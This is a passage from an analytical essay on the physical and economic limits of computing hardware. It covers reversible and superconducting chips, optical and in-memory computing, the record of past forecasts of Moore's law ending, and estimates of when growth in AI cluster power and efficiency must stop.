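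The circuit must also avoid erasing information. To return a wire's charge to the supply, it has to open a path that depends on whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. If the circuit has discarded the inputs that determined this value, it can't select the right path, and the charge goes to ground. Thornton points out that erasing a bit then dissipates the full switching energy, far more than the Landauer limit. Adiabatic chips therefore need reversible gates. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes two inputs through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Unwanted outputs accumulate until the chip runs the calculation backward to clear them, which takes extra circuits and time.

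Most adiabatic designs also use two wires for every signal, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and charge every signal on every cycle. An ordinary circuit loses energy only when a value changes. If a tenth of the values change per cycle, it loses on average 0.05 CV² per signal, so an adiabatic circuit must recover 95 percent of its energy to match it. For arithmetic circuits in which half the values change, it must recover 75 percent.

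### Test chips

The London start-up Vaire Computing tested Ice River, the best-known reversible chip, in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it was the first to put reversible logic and an energy-recycling supply on the same chip. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A chip with a recovery factor of F recovers 1 − 1/F of the driving energy each cycle.

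Ice River's factor was 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz in a 22 nm process, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. The chip therefore recovered 44 and 29 percent of the energy, while simulations had suggested 50 percent. These figures are relative to an ordinary supply that switches abruptly, so they do not show that Ice River would beat a well-designed conventional adder, and at 29 percent it probably would not. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley said the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and would concentrate on it in the second chip. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in April 2026.

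About a dozen earlier programs also made adiabatic test chips. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that many worked, but none led to a large commercial chip. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil that stores the returned energy until the next cycle. Engineers rate a coil by its Q, which is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. Vaire hopes to recover 99.97 percent of the energy with a tiny mechanical resonator, which would need a Q of about 21,000. Copper coils on a chip usually have a Q of 10 to 20. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils instead, but calculates that an AI accelerator like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them.

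Markov argued in 2014 that reversible logic could save little energy because so much of a chip's energy goes into wires. This is a good argument against designs that only avoid erasing information. But adiabatic charging also recovers the charge on wires, although long wires have more resistance and must be charged more slowly.

Cost may be a harder problem. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use for reversible chips because many slow chips can share the work. But by Ho and colleagues' figures, a $30,000 H100 uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If a reversible chip had the same price and power, replacing one at full speed with two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity over that period but cost another $30,000. That makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or the owner cannot get more electricity.

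### Superconducting logic and its refrigerator

Below a certain temperature, superconductors carry current without resistance. Superconducting logic circuits switch with Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors, and store bits as tiny circulating currents. These circuits use less energy to switch than conventional chips and lose less in their wires. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites papers whose titles give a measured loss of 10^−20 joules in an adiabatic superconducting circuit in 2013 and a loss of 24 k_B T per junction in an 8-bit adder in 2019. At 4 kelvin, 24 k_B T is 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half the Landauer limit at room temperature.

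But a refrigerator has to pump this heat from 4 kelvin up to about 300. Thermodynamics sets the least work W for removing heat Q:

W = Q × (300 − 4) / 4 = 74 Q.

Large helium plants reach about a quarter of this ideal efficiency and small laboratory coolers often about 1 percent. The last two columns include the work of the refrigerator:

| Refrigerator | Watts per watt of heat removed | Adder of 2019, joules per junction | Circuit of 2013, joules |
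|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 74 | 1.0 × 10^−19 | 7.5 × 10^−19 |
| 25 percent of ideal | 296 | 3.9 × 10^−19 | 3.0 × 10^−18 |
| 1 percent of ideal | 7,400 | 9.8 × 10^−18 | 7.4 × 10^−17 |

With a large cooling plant, the adder's total energy is almost exactly the 4 × 10^−19 joules that a reliable switch needs at room temperature. That is about 250 times less than the 10^−16 joules that today's best conventional gates use, though a superconducting gate needs more than one junction. With a small cooler, most of the advantage disappears.

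Cooling also cannot reduce total energy use below the Landauer limit at room temperature. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 1/75 as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but removing that heat with even an ideal refrigerator raises the total energy by a factor of 75, which cancels the saving.

*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, October 2026) describes a memory bit made from a single whirlpool of current in a superconductor. The bit uses an estimated five times the minimum energy physics permits and is said to be a million times as efficient as today's chips. Cooling it with a refrigerator that runs at a quarter of the ideal efficiency would reduce that advantage to about 3,400 times.

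Building a large memory is much harder than making one good memory bit. Superconducting circuits can run at hundreds of gigahertz, but Berkeley Lab's *Matching or Exceeding Moore's Law* calls access to memory "very expensive". The circuits are also large. In a commercial process that DeBenedictis describes, wires in the layer for coils are at least 0.8 micrometers wide and 1 micrometer apart, a pitch about 80 times that of the finest wires on a 2 nm chip. Markov noted that some superconducting circuits had operated reversibly and used less energy than the Landauer limit, but apparently could not scale to large sizes.

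### Light for moving data

An electrical link uses more energy per bit as distance increases. An optical link turns bits into pulses of light, which lose little energy in a fiber. Nearly all its energy goes into the laser and the conversion at each end, whether the fiber is one meter long or a hundred.

Fibers also carry far more data. *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) gives a maximum of 54 gigabits per second for a copper wire and 1 to 10 terabits per second for a fiber that carries many colors of light at once. These figures differ by a factor of about 20 to 200, not the five orders of magnitude that Shalf claims. To get the full benefit, the optics have to go inside the processor's package. If optical links only replaced the copper ones outside it, the electrical connections out of the package would still limit the flow of data.

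Optical links don't reduce the energy used by arithmetic, and they wouldn't save energy over a chip's short wires because converting between electrical and optical signals would use more than it saved. In the DARPA group's 2008 exascale design, the network and disks used 16 of the 68 picojoules per operation, so even links that used no energy would have cut the total by less than a quarter.

### Computing inside the memory

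Analog in-memory chips avoid fetching stored numbers by calculating where the numbers are kept. They represent each number in a table by the conductance of a small device and apply the inputs as voltages. The current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet in a shared wire add up, so an array of these devices does a whole column of multiplications and additions in one step.

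The devices and the measurement of the output limit the accuracy of the result. Some chips use capacitors instead of conductances, and heat alone makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by √(k_B T/C). For a capacitance of 2 femtofarads (2 × 10^−15 farads), this is 1.4 millivolts, so a 1.5-volt signal has about 1,000 distinguishable levels, or 10 bits. Each further bit requires halving the noise, which takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy. Double precision, which has 53 significant bits, would require a capacitor of about 150 billion farads.

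Differences between devices usually matter sooner. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that combines analog arithmetic with charge recovery. The chip has 16 artificial neurons and classifies black-and-white images of arrows, each 8 by 8 pixels, as pointing up, down, left or right. The software version was right 98.65 percent of the time, and five copies of the chip were on average 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Voltages inside the chip differed from the simulation by about 18 millivolts, and most errors occurred where the chip had to decide between two nearly equal voltages.

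The chip used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent design without charge recovery, but that design was only simulated. The measurement covered only the power supply for the arithmetic, not the whole chip. The chip ran at one megahertz, about a thousandth of a GPU's clock speed. Its capacitors are large, with one 2-femtofarad unit covering as much area as about 350 of TSMC's densest memory cells. Raghav and colleagues fixed the network's numbers in the hardware, so the chip cannot learn a new task.

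Markov doubts that analog processors can run long calculations without errors, so scientific simulations are poor candidates.

### Transistors with a steeper slope

The room-temperature minimum of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current applies only to electrons that climb over a transistor's energy barrier. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead, and the gate shifts the energy levels on either side to allow or block this tunneling. High-energy electrons have no matching level to enter, so they contribute little to leakage.

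With a slope of 30 millivolts, a transistor would need 120 millivolts instead of 240 to make its on current 10,000 times its off current. If the supply voltage could also be halved, from 0.7 to 0.35 volts, switching transistors and wires would take a quarter of the energy. Experimental tunnel transistors have achieved slopes below 60 millivolts, but usually only at currents too small for fast logic. Shalf helped survey possible CMOS transistor replacements for the White House science office and found many candidates, but none had been clearly proven in the laboratory.

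A DARPA program aims for 25 times the performance per watt by running CMOS at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which gives transistors a steeper switching slope. If that target excludes the refrigerator's energy use, a cooler running at a quarter of the ideal efficiency would reduce the gain to about twofold.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, but a measurement reveals only n bits, so the machine cannot try every answer and read out the best one. An algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel one another, and programmers know how to do this only for problems with a suitable structure, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules. Markov notes that quantum computers are no faster at sorting, and Shalf notes that they would be of little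 use for word processing or graphics. Quantum computers also need many extra qubits to correct errors. A supercomputer could use one for certain subproblems, but would still do ordinary arithmetic on digital chips.

### From the laboratory to the factory

The quickest changes to make are those that keep the basic transistor. IBM showed a 2 nm test chip in 2021, and TSMC put its own 2 nm process into production in 2025. In June 2026 IBM presented a stacked-transistor chip that it calls "sub-1 nanometer". The chip could reach the market in about five years, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). It is up to 70 percent more energy efficient than the 2021 chip. At that rate, efficiency would double every six or seven years.

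The FinFET, which changed the transistor's shape, took about ten years to go from basic device physics to mainstream use. Shalf expects a truly new device to take one to two decades of sustained research. Reversible logic has already taken longer. JASON recommended it to the US government in 1984, and DARPA later paid for a test chip, but no commercial processor uses it yet.

Vaire is much more optimistic. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) quotes Earley's goal of a 4,000-fold improvement within 10 to 15 years, and Vaire expects all computing to be reversible in 15 years. If the goal refers to the recovery factor, that factor would have to double every 15 months to get from Ice River's 1.41 to 4,000 by 2040, which is faster than the fastest doubling under Koomey's law.

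Shalf estimates that a new device that worked convincingly in the laboratory today would reach mass production between 2036 and 2046. Conventional chips may come close to their limit in the 2040s, so a replacement could arrive in time, but only if a laboratory demonstrates it soon. Optical links and in-memory circuits can mostly be made in existing factories and should arrive earlier. Adiabatic chips for neural networks could also arrive earlier. For double-precision arithmetic, none of the hardware in this section is likely to save much energy before the late 2030s.

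## Past and present forecasts of when growth will end

Since at least 1971, physicists and engineers have predicted the transistor size or the date at which chips would stop improving. Most were wrong, for different reasons, and a few were more accurate than people remember.

### Insulators, light, noise and heat

Hoeneisen and Mead (1971), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, calculated how small a transistor could be before its insulator broke down or current punched through from source to drain. They put the shortest possible channel at a tenth of the shortest then in use, and the densest possible chip at 10^7 to 10^8 transistors per square centimeter. This was a bold forecast at the time, since the Intel 4004, released that year, had 2,300 transistors. A Rubin die now has about 2 × 10^10 per square centimeter, 200 times their upper figure. They knew the physics of their transistors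 well, but engineers later lowered the voltage, changed the insulator and wrapped the gate around the channel.

Several forecasts of the limits of lithography proved wrong. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), Moore recalled thinking that one micrometer, about two wavelengths of visible light, was the smallest feature size the industry would reach. After the move to ultraviolet light, he expected the limit to be a quarter of a micrometer. Physics Today attributed the one-micrometer limit to "skeptics" when factories were already printing half-micrometer features. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 micrometers, though he admitted that some people had said the same about one micrometer. Lenses and 193-nanometer lasers eventually printed a half-pitch of about 36 nanometers in one exposure, a fifth of Moore's 0.18-micrometer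 limit. Moore had underestimated the engineers, who found, for example, that a high-contrast photoresist can turn a blurred image into a sharp line.

*VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, made a more accurate forecast by extending a trend. Features had shrunk 13 percent a year since 1958, and at that rate they would reach 0.1 micrometers around 2000. Transistors were about that size at the end of 2002, according to *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002).

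The warning in Dumé's headline came from Laszlo Kish of Texas A&M University, who argued in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that thermal noise could end Moore's law within six to eight years. This noise, about √(k_B T/C), grows as circuits shrink and their capacitance C falls. Kish expected supply voltages to keep falling as clocks got faster, until noise began to flip bits at around 40 nanometers. Kish and Li (2005) repeated the warning in *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?* and took Intel's trouble with its 65 nm process as a sign that miniaturization was nearly over. Intel introduced its 45 nm generation in 2007.

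Kish's formula is correct, but leakage kept the voltage from falling much further, and clock speeds leveled off. A gate that uses 10^−16 joules at 0.7 volts has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads and noise of about 4.5 millivolts, less than a hundredth of the supply voltage.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues made a more durable argument in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003). They modeled a switch as an electron in one of two wells and found that it could be as small as about a nanometer. But a chip packed with such switches would give off millions of watts per square centimeter, and known cooling methods could remove only several hundred. Heat would therefore force designers to choose between more transistors and faster ones, and clock speeds did level off about two years later.

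Zhirnov and colleagues were less accurate about details. They expected great difficulty at the 22 nm generation, which the industry had planned for 2016. Intel introduced a process with that name in 2011, although its gates were 26 nanometers long instead of the planned 9. The industry also had no known way to remove the 93 watts of heat per square centimeter that it projected for 2016, but Nvidia's Rubin GPU now gives off at least 134.

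### Money and atoms

In 1995, Moore worried even more about cost than about optics. He expected that a production tool that had cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million. If the chip industry's revenue stayed on trend, it would reach 1 percent of the world's economic output around 2005 and 10 percent around 2025. Moore doubted that it could go much above 1 percent and expected finance to determine how fast the technology advanced. He was right about revenue. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) cites a Gartner figure of $602 billion for 2022, which is about 0.6 percent of world output. But transistor counts kept doubling roughly every two years for another quarter of a century.

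*Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) reports that Robert Colwell of DARPA chose 2020 as the earliest date for the end of Moore's law and conceded that it might be 2022. Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* reports that Colwell thought the end might have as much to do with economics as with physics. Merritt defined the law as a doubling of the transistors on the same piece of silicon every two years, and by that definition Colwell was right. Density would have had to rise eightfold between NVIDIA's A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, but it rose threefold.

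Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reports that chipmakers expected in the 2015 edition of their roadmap that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical by 2021 and that they would stack them instead. Shalf notes that the roadmap from only two years earlier had put the end of shrinking a decade later than the 2015 edition did. Both parts of the 2015 forecast were premature, because TSMC is still shrinking transistors and imec does not expect stacked transistors to be in production until around 2033.

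The slowdown was real, however. The 2015 edition of a predecessor to IEEE's current roadmap set targets for each new generation, due every two to three years. Each was to halve the area and the energy per switch and make a die 35 to 40 percent cheaper. By comparison, TSMC's step from N2 to A14 takes three years and reduces logic area by 19 percent.

Shalf's 2020 paper predicted that Moore's law would flatten by 2025. He had given the same date in a conference abstract, *The Future of Digital Computing Beyond Moore's Law*, because he expected chips to reach dimensions of 3 to 5 nanometers, a dozen silicon atoms or fewer, at which designers could no longer control charge in the ordinary way. His forecast was close for density, since TSMC's current plans imply one doubling in about ten years. His explanation fits less well, because most dimensions on a "2 nm" chip are still several times larger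 than 5 nanometers, and the difficulty of shrinking wires, contacts and memory cells slowed progress first.

Shalf was much further off about computing as a whole. One of his graphs shows every source of higher performance ending around 2025. In 2019, he also told Berkeley Lab that machines would be smaller in ten years. Instead, LineShine draws twice as much power as Frontier, and the largest AI site needs more than a gigawatt. Shalf did not foresee how much money AI companies would spend.

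### Why forecasts about one technique do better

Forecasts about a single technique have a better record. According to a National Academies volume, it was widely believed around 2002 that conventional scaling would end by 2016 and perhaps as early as 2010.

 

In 2003, Moore predicted that conventional transistors would last another "ten, plus or minus two years" and expected designs with a gate on three sides to follow. Intel switched to such designs in 2011. Moore also guessed that supply voltages would stop falling near one volt, and they have since fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

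People who work with a device can usually predict what will stop it from improving, but they are worse at predicting what will replace it. When clock speeds leveled off, designers added cores, and when growth in transistor density slowed, they turned to lower-precision numbers, larger packages and more electricity. DARPA's 2008 exascale group forecast both limits and replacements. It correctly predicted that clock speeds would stay flat but was far too pessimistic about commercial hardware.

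Competition also helped to keep growth going. Moore (2006) recounts in *Moore's Law at 40* that once companies noticed that a new generation arrived every three years, they tried to get ahead of one another by moving to two. He also explains an error in his 1975 forecast. His data implied that growth would slow at once, but he predicted that the slowdown would start five years later because he knew of new memory chips in Intel's laboratory. Those chips proved too sensitive to radiation to sell, and growth slowed immediately.

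This record is imperfect evidence because "conventional" is a vague word. A forecaster who predicts the end of conventional chips can claim success after almost any redesign.

### Are substitutes running out?

Shalf is pessimistic because he thinks the industry has few techniques left to switch to. He argued in 2020 that GPUs had given "a one-time jump in performance" rather than a new path of exponential growth. CMOS had no proven successor, and he thought the search for one had started a decade too late. The remaining options were specialized chips and better packaging.

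Specialization can give large gains. Anton, a machine built only to simulate the motion of molecules, ran these simulations nearly 180 times as fast as general supercomputers of its time. But such a machine costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it can become obsolete if scientists' needs change. Shalf also repeated economists' warning that rich markets such as AI would get custom chips while everyone else would be left with chips that improve more slowly. This has largely come true, as the stalled efficiency of double-precision machines shows.

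Failure to see a substitute is weak evidence that none will appear. Moore said in 1995 that he had never been able to see more than a couple of generations ahead, yet new generations kept arriving. The better argument for Shalf's side is that several recent substitutes have calculable limits. Designers can halve a 4-bit number only twice more, memory bonded on top of a processor can hardly get closer, and no site can use more electricity than the world generates. Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is only 1.2 times that of the H100 after four years, which suggests that these limits already matter.

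### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest AI training run that electricity, chip production, training data and delays between chips would each allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, and Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. If the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in early 2029.

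In 2022, Epoch AI built a statistical model of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the gains in speed. Assuming that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, Epoch AI predicted that GPU progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. The model did not cover the shorter number formats that have accounted for much of the progress since.

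Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, starts from energy instead. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they command, and Sharma asks how much computing each rank could support:

computing speed = share of power used for computing × total power × efficiency.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, counting all forms of energy. Sharma estimates that AI hardware in real use performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, so that much power would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit AI today. The 2 × 10^25 figure is generous because it includes the fuel used in cars and furnaces, and the world's electricity alone would support about a fifth as much computation.

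Sharma also projects the size of the largest training run to 2035, starting from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and using three growth rates. The lowest rate comes from a line through twelve well-known models, and dropping one outlier would make that line steeper. In the last column, the energy used per run is assumed to grow 100- to 1,000-fold.

| Growth per year | Largest run in 2035, in FLOP | Efficiency gain needed |
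|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10^31.4 | about 100 times |
| 4.2 times | 10^32.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 10 times | 10^35.5 | 1 million to 10 million times |

Sharma calls the first two rows feasible and treats the last as a stress test, because it approaches or exceeds the Landauer limit. Even the first looks doubtful. A 100-fold efficiency gain in nine years means doubling every 1.35 years, a pace that Koomey found only for vacuum-tube computers. At the recent rate of 1.34-fold a year, efficiency would rise 14-fold. The starting point is also out of date, because Grok 4 had already used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If training compute starts at 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and grows 3.5-fold a year, a single run in 2035 would need about 8,000 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the world's annual electricity.

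### A combined estimate

A cluster's speed is its power times its efficiency, so the doublings left in each add up. Dividing the total by the number of doublings per year gives a rough date at which growth must end:

years left = (doublings left in power + doublings left in efficiency) / doublings per year.

The largest site now needs about 1.24 gigawatts. If it could grow to 1 percent of the world's electricity, or 36 gigawatts, its power could double another 4.9 times. If conventional chips end up about 40 times as efficient as the H100, they will be 33 times as efficient as Rubin, which adds 5.0 doublings. The leading AI clusters have grown 2.5-fold a year, or 1.32 doublings. At that rate, the combined 9.9 doublings would take 7.5 years, which gives an estimate of 2034 for the end of growth.

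The table varies both the room left for growth and the pace of growth. In the slow case, power triples every five years and efficiency grows 1.34-fold a year, so speed doubles 0.74 times a year. The middle case follows the 2.5-fold trend. In the fast case, speed doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has done recently.

| Largest site | Efficiency gain over Rubin | Doublings left | Slow | Middle | Fast |
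|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 gigawatts | 16 times | 6.9 | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 36 gigawatts | 33 times | 9.9 | 2040 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 360 gigawatts | 170 times | 15.6 | 2047 | 2038 | 2035 |

These dates are calculated as if power and efficiency were interchangeable, but the two would reach their limits at different times. If power doubles every year, the site reaches 36 gigawatts in 2031, when chip efficiency has doubled only two of the five times it can. Speed would then double every 2.4 years, through efficiency alone, until about 2038. Growth would therefore slow from its present pace three years before the formula's date and stop four years after it.

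The formula also leaves out any successor to conventional chips. Hardware 1,000 times as efficient would allow ten more doublings, which clusters growing at the middle rate would use up in seven and a half years.
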